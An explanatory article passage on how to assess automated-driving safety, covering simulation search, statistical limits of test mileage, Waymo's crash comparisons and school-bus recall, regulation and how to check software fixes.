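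Engineers next work out which conditions were necessary for each crash. They can return one parameter at a time to a harmless value and rerun the scenario. If the car still hits the cones after they remove the rain, the rain was not necessary. They can also give the decision software a perfect description of the scene to separate perception failures from decision failures. Perhaps 170 of the 200 crashes require a low sun and a van that changes lanes late, 25 involve a lorry that closes the gap during a merge, and five occur only on a wet bend. The team then has three faults to investigate instead of 200 separate crashes.

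The assessment should rank the failures by severity and by how often they would occur in real traffic. The number of times the search found each failure is a poor guide, because it mainly reflects which conditions the search tested most. The five crashes on the wet bend may represent the most common of the three failures in real traffic.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework* groups failures by measurements such as collisions and timeouts, then looks for common themes in the language model's descriptions. This makes a long list easier to read, but the descriptions give the intended result, which may differ from what happened. The description of the worst layout mentions a clear corridor meant to make it more reliable than an earlier version. Collisions fell from 144 to 89 in 50 runs, but timeouts rose from 2 to 15. Engineers should therefore check every theme against the actual layout and the recorded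 run.

A track test can then show whether the fault exists in the real car. The test works best when it covers both sides of the point where the simulation changes from a pass to a failure. If the simulated car stops when the van moves away 95 metres before the cones but hits them when the van moves away at 85 metres, the team can place soft cones on a track and try 100, 90 and 80 metres, several times each, with the sun equally low. If the real car stops every time, the simulation may understate how well the car performs, or the glare on the track may have been weaker. The recorded distance at which the camera detected the cones helps to distinguish these explanations. A track test can confirm a fault but can't measure how often it occurs, since no team could stage enough ordinary runs to measure a rate of one in a million.

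### Does this find "unknown unknowns"?

Developers sometimes claim that automated search reveals unknown unknowns, meaning dangers nobody had thought to look for. In one sense this is fair. Nobody had programmed Sun and colleagues' simulator to treat a hesitant restart after a cut-in as a cause of rear-end collisions, and ISO 21448 classes a hazardous scenario as unknown until somebody identifies it.

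But the search found a new combination of conditions that people had chosen to vary. If the motorway team's simulator varies the sun, the cones, the van and the lorry, the search can find a dangerous combination that no engineer would have guessed. It will never produce a worker who waves traffic through the closure, however long it runs, because the simulator has no such worker.

Language models and world models enlarge the search space because they can suggest objects nobody listed, such as an elephant or a sofa. This is probably their most valuable contribution. Their training data, their instructions and what the simulator can represent still limit what they suggest, and their suggestions are biased, as shown by the agents' tendency to use the maximum number of obstacles. A team that wants to find a missing kind of actor should therefore also observe real roadworks and involve reviewers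 who did not build the simulator.

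## Estimating how many kinds of failure remain unfound

Estimating what a simulator leaves out requires data from real roads. Those data can show both how often a car crashes and how often it meets a kind of trouble nobody has recorded before, and the two are easy to confuse. A car can have a poor crash record without any new failures, for example if it scrapes the same kind of kerb every week, and it can keep misreading roadworks in new ways without ever crashing.

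### How low the crash rate could be

Suppose crashes happen independently, at a steady rate of λ per mile. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is then $e^{-\lambda n}$. To find the 95% upper limit after a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. By the same rule, a handover trial must test about 300 drivers without a failure to show a failure rate below 1%.

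Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research organisation RAND, asked how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so

$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the same figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover that distance, and they would have to do it without a death. One death would raise the distance needed to show the same limit to about 435 million miles.

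Even a safe car could easily fail this test of driving 275 million miles without a death. A car exactly as safe as a human driver has a 95% chance of failing, and one that is ten times safer has a 26% chance. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before a car is released.

Software updates add another problem, because the rule assumes that the rate stays the same. Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles without a death, installs new software and drives another 20 million, also without a death. Counting all the miles gives an upper limit of 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, but counting only the new version's miles gives a limit of 15. The lower figure is valid only if the update did not increase the risk, and updates can introduce faults, as one did with Cruise's articulated-bus fault. Discarding all the old miles would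 be too strict if the new version changed only how the car parks. An assessor should ask for both figures, along with evidence that the two versions drive alike.

### How often a new kind of trouble appears

Suppose the motorway system drives a million kilometres, and engineers sort the unexpected events it encountered into 60 kinds, 24 of which occurred only once. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 based on an idea of Alan Turing's, uses the number of kinds seen only once to predict how often new kinds will appear.

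Let kind *i* occur at a rate of $\lambda_i$ per kilometre. The probability that it has not appeared after *n* kilometres is $e^{-\lambda_i n}$, so new kinds turn up at a rate of

$$\sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i n}$$

The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is

$$\sum_i \lambda_i n\, e^{-\lambda_i n}$$

which is *n* times as large. Dividing the number seen once, $N_1$, by the distance therefore estimates the rate of new kinds:

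$$\frac{N_1}{n} = \frac{24}{1{,}000{,}000 \text{ km}} \approx \text{one in } 42{,}000 \text{ km}$$

The estimate does not depend on the total of 60. It is rough because it is based on only 24 kinds, and its 95% range runs from about one new kind per 28,000 kilometres to one per 65,000. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 100 kilometres a day should encounter two or three new kinds a day at first.

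The calculation works even if some kinds are more common than others, but it depends on how the engineers sort failures into kinds. If they merged the 24 kinds seen once into 12 pairs, each pair would count as one kind seen twice, and the estimate would drop to zero even though the failures were the same. The team should therefore define "kind" before counting, and an assessor could have a second group sort the same log.

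Engineers also have to notice and record each surprise, such as a car drifting towards a cone, or it will be missing from the log. Repeated encounters with the same cause distort the count too. If 50 cars pass one badly marked closure in a week, the log may show 50 cases of one kind of failure, even though they all came from a single unusual closure.

The estimate's most restrictive assumption is that future driving resembles past driving. An estimate from a million summer kilometres, which include no snow-covered cones, applies to more summer driving but can be far too low for January. It can also be too low for another city if road crews there use different signs or trams share lanes with cars. The team can check for this during the first 100,000 kilometres in the new city. The old estimate predicts about 2.4 new kinds of failure over that distance, so finding 15 would be strong evidence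 that it does not apply there.

Good-Turing estimates the rate at which new kinds appear, but not how many remain. A related estimate by the statistician Anne Chao gives an approximate minimum, which is the square of the number of kinds seen once divided by twice the number seen twice. If the team saw 24 kinds once and 12 kinds twice, the minimum is 24² / (2 × 12) = 24 unseen kinds. The actual number of unseen kinds could be many thousands, if each is far rarer.

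### Koopman's heavy tail

The number of unfound kinds of failure determines whether fixing them one by one will work. For example, two cars might each have a dangerous failure of a kind engineers haven't found once every million miles. The first car could have ten such kinds, each occurring once in 10 million miles, and the second ten thousand, each occurring once in 10 billion miles. If engineers find and fix ten kinds in each car, the first has none left. The second still has 9,990 and fails once every 1,001,000 miles or so, an improvement of 0.1%.

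Koopman (2018) makes this argument with a billion miles of testing, in which cars meet a surprise every million miles on average. If there were 100 equally common kinds of surprise, the cars would meet each kind about ten times, and with luck engineers could fix them all. If there were 100,000 kinds at the same total rate, the cars would meet only about 1% of them, and fixing those would raise the average distance between surprises to just 1.01 million miles. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never make an automated car safe enough.

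Whether real roads are like this is an empirical question, and Koopman puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on a slide about the real world. An operator with a well-kept log could tell which of Koopman's two cars is closer to its own case by counting the kinds of surprise that occurred exactly once. Both cars would have about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles, but the car with 100 kinds would almost certainly have none that occurred exactly once, while the car with 100,000 kinds would have about 990.

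The best reply to Koopman is that engineers rarely fix one kind of failure at a time. A car that learns to slow down for any solid object in its path, however it classifies the object, may handle sofas, ladders and fallen signs it has never encountered. If this ability covers 4,000 of the 10,000 kinds, it removes 40% of the risk, whereas ten separate fixes would remove 0.1%. Remote assistance is also a general remedy, provided the car recognises that it needs help.

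Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives reasons to doubt that general skills will cover enough rare cases. Many rare cases are unusual combinations of ordinary things. A pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign and a worker holding a portable one can look alike, but only the worker can turn the sign round to let the car go. The car may also be too confident in an unfamiliar situation to ask for help. Retraining may not fix even a known problem. Koopman cites a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

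To measure how well a general fix works on other kinds of failure, a team could develop it using half of the rare kinds in its log and test the car on the other half. If the car handles 5 of 12 kinds that weren't used in development, the fix covers more than the examples it was built from. This result may still overestimate how well the fix would work on kinds nobody has seen, since these are probably rarer and stranger.

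### BMW's calculation for a Level 3 system

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW assessed its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. BMW avoids much of the mileage problem by dividing the risk into parts that engineers can measure separately. For a short-lived hazard scenario, the injury rate is

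$$\lambda_{\text{injury}} = \lambda_s \times p_b \times p_c \times p_i$$

where $\lambda_s$ is how often the scenario occurs, $p_b$ the probability that the system behaves dangerously in it, $p_c$ the probability that this causes a collision, and $p_i$ the probability that the collision causes an injury of the chosen severity.

In one of the paper's examples, the car ahead swerves around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane. The example assumes, for illustration, that this scenario occurs once every 50 hours, that a collision is certain if the system does not react, and that 10% of collisions are fatal. To keep the scenario to at most one fatal crash per billion hours, the system can fail to react in at most 5 of every 10 million encounters.

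Werling and colleagues estimate that showing this directly would take about two million encounters without a failure. At one every 50 hours, that is 100 million hours of driving. Even this is lenient by the rule of three, which would require six million. The difference arises because the paper uses an average estimate of the failure probability,

$$\hat p = \frac{\text{failures} + 1}{\text{trials} + 2}$$

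rather than a 95% upper limit. With no failures in many trials, this average is about a third of the limit.

The engineers therefore build the system so that it can tolerate a failed sensor. A camera, a radar and a lidar each check for obstacles, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. Suppose they miss 0, 1 and 2 obstacles in 1,000 encounters. The formula gives failure probabilities of about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is

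$$p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

Showing this for the whole system would take about 100,000 encounters, so testing the sensors separately cuts the work by a factor of about 100.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, something defeats two sensors at once. The failure probability rises to about 1.1 × 10<sup>-4</sup>, ten times the estimate, yet a test of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of missing such a case. Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar can both have trouble separating a stationary object from its background, and that rain both shortens detection distances and lengthens braking distances. They represent such shared causes in a Bayesian network, a model of which quantities affect which others. They justify treating the remaining failures as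 independent by citing the different types of sensor and separate training data, but acknowledge that any leftover dependence is hard to estimate because failures are so rare.

Data from customers' cars show how often a scenario occurs and at what speeds, but these cars have older sensors, so a smaller development fleet and staged track tests provide data on the new ones. Accident records and crash models supply the injury risks. Experts suggest which conditions might matter, and experiments check their suggestions. In an example with artificial data, the angle of the stopped vehicle affected detection only at higher speed. Changing one condition at a time over 100 runs did not reveal this effect, but combining the conditions over 96 runs did.

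A simulation then draws random values from all these distributions. In the example, 100,000 simulated encounters gave 1.12 severe or fatal injury crashes per million hours, more than seven times the human rate of 0.15 for all scenarios together. The sampling error was about ±19%, which doesn't include errors in the model. The car's speed contributed most to the simulated risk. Fleet data showed that the stopped vehicles came from congested neighbouring lanes, so the engineers limited how much faster the car could drive than the traffic beside it.

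This is a much better use of limited data than counting miles, and it shows engineers where to improve the car. But the total covers only the listed scenarios, so a missing scenario adds nothing to the calculated risk. Werling and colleagues say that no method they know of "can claim completeness". They also leave software bugs out of the calculation and rely on the development measures in ISO 26262 to make such bugs rare enough.

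BMW monitors its cars on the road to look for scenarios missing from its list. A team examines every automatic stop in the fleet and can switch the system off on roads where incidents cluster. Applying Good-Turing to the incidents that fit no listed scenario would estimate how quickly new scenarios are still appearing. The published examples are not BMW's actual results, so outsiders can assess the method but not the car's calculated risk.

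### Waymo compared with human drivers

Robotaxis have driven far enough to compare some of their crash rates directly with those of human drivers. Waymo compares its cars' crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas, excluding freeways. By March 2026, its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver. The counts and ranges below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and treat the human rate as exact.

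| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 50 | 94% | 83 to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 156 | 863 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 66 | 371 | 82% | 77 to 86% |

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June, and Waymo (2026) estimates that they had prevented 841 injury crashes by then. The company's latest figure for serious crashes is a 95% reduction (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

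Results for single cities need more caution. Up to March, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles or Austin, which it reports as a 100% reduction. By the rule of three, the true rate in Los Angeles could still be almost 40% of the human rate. In Austin, with only 15.8 million miles, the upper limit is 0.19 serious crashes per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.17, so the result is compatible with no improvement.

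Waymo also says it has too few miles for a separate result on fatal crashes. Its total is now close to RAND's threshold of 275 million miles, but that threshold applies only if there are no deaths, the comparison uses a single national death rate, and the software doesn't change. Waymo's figures combine many software versions because splitting them would leave too few miles for each.

An independent comparison by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's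 rate implies roughly 64 crashes, so chance alone gives the 68% reduction a 95% range of about 60% to 76%.

The results differed widely between cities. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and a 4% increase in Austin based on a small sample. Waymo's own figures for injury crashes instead show a larger reduction in San Francisco (90%) than in Los Angeles (62%).

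The two studies count different crashes, which may explain much of this. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent standards for what counts as police-reportable may have affected the San Francisco result. The results also depend on the human benchmark, which Waymo adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive. Its human injury rate is three times as high for San Francisco as for Los Angeles. The overall benefit looks well supported, but the exact percentage for a city depends heavily on such choices.

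Analysts must also choose how to account for unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from police records and raises the human rate accordingly. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 73% instead of 82%. IIHS had to decide from written descriptions which Waymo crashes were comparable, and its study, *Rise of the machines*, says this method will be unsustainable as fleets grow.

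Empty cars might also make the injury figures look better, since nobody inside can get hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as crashes that caused injuries. This is a good answer, although it does not show exactly how many injuries were avoided because cars were empty.

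The comparison group also includes drunk drivers and old cars. But the difference remains when the human drivers have newer cars. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering more than 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers of recent models.

In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (January 2026), Zipper argued that the question was still open. The IIHS study has since made that position hard to defend for Waymo's reported crashes in the cities the study covered, but it remains reasonable for deaths, freeways and other companies' cars. Koopman raises a different objection in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, that less total harm is only the starting point for deciding whether a car is safe enough.

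### Why fewer crashes and new failures go together

Waymo's repeated recalls are consistent with its low crash rate. The cars rarely make some common human mistakes, such as running off the road, and their own mistakes have so far caused fewer injuries than the human mistakes they replaced. Even if a new kind of failure had caused all 156 of Waymo's injury crashes, the total would still be 82% below the human figure.

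Many new failures also never enter the crash statistics. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, for example, so the closed-lane incidents could not have affected it.

A large fleet also encounters rare situations far more often than any one driver. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026, or more than half a million a day. At that rate, they would encounter a once-in-a-million-miles event about every two days, while a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would need 83 years to cover a million miles. At Waymo's earlier injury rates, 50 million miles would bring about 36 injury crashes, compared with 196 at the human benchmark rate. If the cars also encountered one new kind of problem per million miles, they would encounter 50 in the same three months. Doubling the fleet would double the number of reports of such problems each month, even if each car drove as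 safely as before.

New kinds of failure still matter, because the past crash rate is a poor guide to a danger the fleet has not encountered, and every car may respond to that danger in the same wrong way. Operators could make this risk easier to judge by publishing, for each city and software version, the miles driven, the kinds of surprise recorded and the number of kinds seen only once. If the number of kinds seen only once keeps growing in proportion to the miles, the fleet is encountering new kinds of surprise as fast as ever, even if it has few crashes.

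## Deciding on release and checking that later fixes work

The main document for deciding whether an automated car may go on sale or carry passengers is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### A short argument about the cones

A hypothetical safety case for the motorway system might include the claim that the car will enter a lane closed by cones less than once in 100,000 closures. Four smaller claims would support it.

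| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car detects the closure in time to stop | Tests at 400 closures without a miss, some in rain or low sun |
| Once it has detected the closure, it stays out of the lane | 20,000 simulated runs with a perfect description of the scene |
| If the driver does not respond, it stops before the cones | Track runs from 130 km/h with an unresponsive driver |
| The tests resemble the closures customers will meet | Comparison with a year of roadworks records |

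Even if all the evidence is correct, a reviewer could still defeat the argument by showing that no test used cones to close the neighbouring lane. The tests would then cover only half of the claim. The Waymo cars that entered closed lanes in the Bay Area in May 2026 did so from the open lane beside them. The team could narrow the claim to closures of the car's own lane, but then the safety case would not cover the risk of a car moving from an open lane into a closed one.

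By the rule of three, 400 closures without a miss show only that the car misses fewer than about one in 133. The claim is 750 times stricter, so it depends almost entirely on the simulation and on the assumption that the simulation matches the real car.

### Acceptance criteria and the power to refuse

The limit of one entry in 100,000 closures is an acceptance criterion. At that limit, a fleet that meets 10,000 closures a day would enter a closed lane every ten days on average. If people are working near the entry point in one case out of 20, a car would drive in among them about every 200 days. The people who approve the limit should see these intervals as well as the rate, because the rate alone looks strict. They should set the limit before they see the results, as with the pass rule for a single test.

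Because a good total can hide a new danger, each serious hazard needs its own limit as well.

Some known problems will still be open at release. For each, the safety case should name the person responsible, a deadline and a restriction that applies until then. If a simulation search has shown that the car fails to detect cones on wet bends, the manufacturer might make the system unavailable in rain. The safety case then also needs evidence that the car can detect rain reliably.

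The reviewers should not report to the manager whose launch they could delay, and at least one of them needs the authority to refuse release. An outside assessor can ask when they last refused or postponed a release, and what happened next. If they never have, it is more likely that they see the evidence too late or cannot stop a release than that the developers are excellent.

### What the standards require

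UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case with a complete argument, supporting evidence and independent assessment. It includes long lists of things that developers tend to forget, but it sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular test. Philip Koopman was its principal author.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, April 2025) covers the whole life of a Level 3 or Level 4 system. Developers have to define the feature and its risk acceptance criteria, then design, verify and validate it. After release, they have to monitor it, control changes and deal with crashes. The document exempts systems that were already in operation or under development at publication, so an assessor should not assume that an older system follows it. ISO marked the document for revision in December 2025.

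ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, applies to the neural network that recognises the cones. It covers the safety argument for AI components, the data used to train and test them, and their behaviour in service. It also covers periodic re-evaluation of the argument, and new validation and approval after retraining. A reviewer of the motorway system could use it to ask whether the training data include cones in low sun, and who repeats the tests when the network changes.

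A developer could follow all three documents and still overlook the neighbouring lane. The documents make such a gap easier for a reviewer to find, but only if the reviewer knows something about roadworks.

### Who checks in each country

| Regime | Check before release | Powers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets the safety standards | NHTSA can demand data, investigate defects and order recalls |
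| UN regulation on automated driving | An approval authority audits the manufacturer, assesses the safety case and has the vehicle tested | The manufacturer reports incidents, and the authority can withdraw approval |
| Great Britain | The government authorises the vehicle and holds a named company responsible for how it drives | Inspectors investigate incidents, and the government can suspend the authorisation |
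| China | A ministry approves Level 3 models for particular roads, and cities license robotaxi services | Authorities can restrict or suspend the permission |

The American system is in force and gives regulators considerable powers after release. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) warned Waymo of fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million, if it did not answer questions about school buses. States can also require their own permits, which allowed California to ban Waymo from its freeways.

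The UN regulation was due for its final vote in June 2026. Governments then have six months to object, so it should not take effect before the end of the year. It will apply in countries that use the UN's type-approval agreement, which the United States and China have not joined. Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, with a standard based on careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to bring the full regime into force in the second half of 2027. China has run a national pilot programme since 2023 and approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, for limited stretches of road in Beijing and Chongqing.

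Type approval has the advantage that an outside authority examines the system before the public is exposed to it. But the authority examines one version of software that may change every few weeks, and it relies heavily on the manufacturer's own simulations. An American regulator may see much better evidence, from real roads, but only after people have been exposed to the risk.

### The Cybercab inquiry

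On 3 September 2026, Tesla began offering rides in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel, mirrors or brake pedals. NHTSA opened an inquiry the next day. According to ABC News' *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026), Tesla had self-certified the car, and NHTSA announced it would audit the "process and technical data" behind that certification.

Dozens of Tesla's Cybercab taxis were already on the streets, because self-certification lets a company put cars on the road before anyone outside has checked its reasoning. The inquiry does not mean the Cybercab breaks a rule. The car has no brake pedal, but it might still comply if Tesla can show that the requirement does not apply or that the car meets it in another way.

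Even a perfect result would not show that a car drives safely, because the federal standards mainly concern equipment and protection in a crash. A car can meet them and still drive into a closed lane. NHTSA was examining Tesla's driving software separately, in investigations of crashes in poor visibility and of cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. To judge how a driverless car drives, readers need evidence beyond a statement that it "complies with federal safety standards."

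### Monitoring after release

A leading indicator changes before anyone gets hurt. For the motorway system, one such indicator could be how often the car starts braking for cones later than planned. The manufacturer should decide before release which values of the indicator will lead it to restrict the service, as in this invented plan.

| Signal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late braking for cones | Twice the rate in testing | Lower the maximum speed near roadworks |
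| Entry into a closed lane | One case | Make the system unavailable near known roadworks until engineers find the cause |
| Unanswered takeover requests | Twice the rate in trials | Review driver monitoring and limit the system to roads with a free shoulder |
| Complaints from police or road crews | Two about the same behaviour | Search the whole fleet's logs within a day |

Incident reports are slower but harder to ignore. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told the regulator the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). But a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone may never appear in a crash report, so complaints from outsiders are also needed to find such cases.

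They can also show how much the operator's own monitoring misses. Suppose the operator's logs reveal 15 illegal passes, a school district's cameras reveal 20, and 12 appear in both. The logs have caught 12 of the district's 20, or 60%. If they catch the same share of all passes, the total is

$$\frac{15 \times 20}{12} = 25$$

Together, the two sources show 23 different passes, so about two remain unknown. The true number of unknown passes is probably higher, since a pass that is hard to spot in the logs may also be hard to spot on the cameras.

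### Waymo's school-bus recall

On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Most of the fleet was using it by mid-September. The cars already had a feature that made them drive on when they were holding up a priority vehicle, such as a bus. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the new predictions sometimes made the software treat a car waiting for a school bus as if it were holding up the bus. The car then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

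On 22 September, a robotaxi in Atlanta stopped at a school bus, then drove round the front of it and down the other side, near children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report of the incident. In its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged that similar incidents had likely happened before, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

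The news from Atlanta also prompted Austin's school district to review its bus videos, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By 20 November the district had found 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. It could find them because all 519 of its buses carry cameras.

Waymo's engineers had identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. The update reached the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November.

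On 5 November, the first day of that rollout, Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that five of the 19 passes had happened since that assurance. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of the five cars may still have had the old software, so these cases are weak evidence against the update, but they show that Waymo gave its assurance too early.

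The district demanded that Waymo stop driving on school mornings and afternoons. Waymo declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The demand covered more than eight hours a day. A reasonable compromise would have been to keep the cars off streets with scheduled bus stops at pick-up times.

Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed it on 10 December. Every affected car had received the update more than three weeks earlier, so the recall changed nothing on the road. Waymo maintained that the update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year in the district, so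 human drivers set a low standard. Nobody outside Waymo can check the comparison without knowing how many stopped buses each group met.

Austin's count of passes rose from 19 on 20 November to 24 by mid-January, an increase of five in roughly five weeks of school, excluding holidays. The earlier rate of 1.5 a week would have produced about 7.5 on average, and five or fewer about 24% of the time by chance. The count is therefore consistent with a modest improvement or none, but not with a 90% improvement, unless the cars were meeting far more buses than before. With a 90% improvement and the same number of buses, five or more passes would occur in only about one in a thousand such periods.

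One explanation is that the update corrected only one of several causes. Waymo dated the first known event from this cause to 22 September, but The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded six cases since May, before the August software existed. Austin's transport director said that some cars had not stopped for the bus at all, which is a different failure from stopping and then leaving too soon. The NTSB found that on 12 January a car passed a bus after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer, which a new priority rule in the driving software would not correct.

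A school police official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after getting a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". A software update can in principle fix a problem across the whole fleet at once, but only if the engineers have correctly identified its cause.

NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles, on 6 November 2026. A recall query examines whether a recall's remedy was adequate, and it can lead to a new or wider recall. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the opening notice, in which NHTSA says "a majority" of the incidents in the earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA kept the total confidential in the notice.

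The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the two months before the update and 25 in the ten months after it, the monthly rate fell by 75%. Determining whether the update worked requires knowing how often each car met a stopped school bus, a figure NHTSA requested from Waymo in December 2025.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March". This is encouraging, but citations are a poor measure because schools close for the summer, and passing a bus leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the police act. According to Waymo, the first known event, on 22 September, brought no citation. The company's logs of every encounter with a bus would be far better evidence.

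### How to check a fix

The school-bus case suggests a procedure that would work for most software fixes.

1. Reproduce the failure with the old software. If the August release does not drive past the bus in the simulator, a clean run with the new release proves nothing.
2. Describe the defect in general terms. "The car gives too much priority to not obstructing a bus" covers the cause Waymo found. "The car passes a school bus with active signals" also covers a missed stop arm and a wrong remote answer.
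3. Test variants that the engineers did not use to develop the fix. The bus might be across a junction or on the far side of a four-lane road, with its stop arm hidden by a lorry.
4. Retest old behaviour. A car that never moves for a priority vehicle could block a fire engine, and the August release shows that a change to prediction can spoil behaviour around buses that used to be acceptable.
5. Release the fix in stages, and compare cars with the old and new software in the same city during the same weeks. Until the old cars get the fix, keep them away from the hazard where possible.
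6. Write down in advance which result would count as failure, and what the operator will then do.

In early December, after the update, Austin lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours. Waymo brought two cars, which could have completed 96 runs between them if each run took five minutes. Even with no failures, that many runs would show only that the failure rate was below about 3%. The car park also lacked the traffic that had made the software classify a waiting car as an obstruction. The session may have been useful for collecting data on the buses' lights and stop arms, but it could not show that the fix worked. The district recorded two or three more violations afterwards.

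The second step, describing the defect, is probably the hardest to get right. Engineers naturally describe a defect in terms of the code they have just corrected, and a test based on that description will pass. Something similar may explain why Waymo's closed-lane incidents returned after its June 2026 update.

### How many clean encounters are enough

If the old software illegally passed a stopped bus once in 10,000 encounters, the operator needs about 30,000 encounters without a violation to be 95% confident that the new software's rate is lower (by the rule of three, 3/0.0001 = 30,000).

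If 3,000 cars each meet a stopped school bus once every five school days, the fleet has 600 encounters a day and takes ten weeks of school to reach 30,000. A first stage of 100 cars would take 1,500 school days, or more than eight years. The early stages can therefore show that a fix makes things much worse, but they include too few encounters to confirm that it works.

A clean record also doesn't show that the fix removed most of the risk. If the fix only halved the violation rate, the fleet would still have a 22% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a violation. One violation does not prove that the fix failed, so the operator could extend the test to about 47,000 encounters and approve the fix if no second violation occurs. But this option raises the probability of approving a useless fix from 5% to nearly 8%, so the operator has to include it in the plan from the start rather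 than add it after a disappointing result. The plan could also treat three violations in the first 30,000 encounters as failure, since a fix that removed 90% of the risk would have less than a 1 in 200 chance of producing that many.

The operator can get an earlier answer by counting warning signs that occur more often than the failure itself. If cars with the old software crept forward in one of every 500 encounters while the stop arm was out, 1,500 encounters without creeping would show an improvement, and the fleet would reach that number in less than three school days. The operator would still need the longer count, because a car that never detects the stop arm drives past at normal speed without creeping first.
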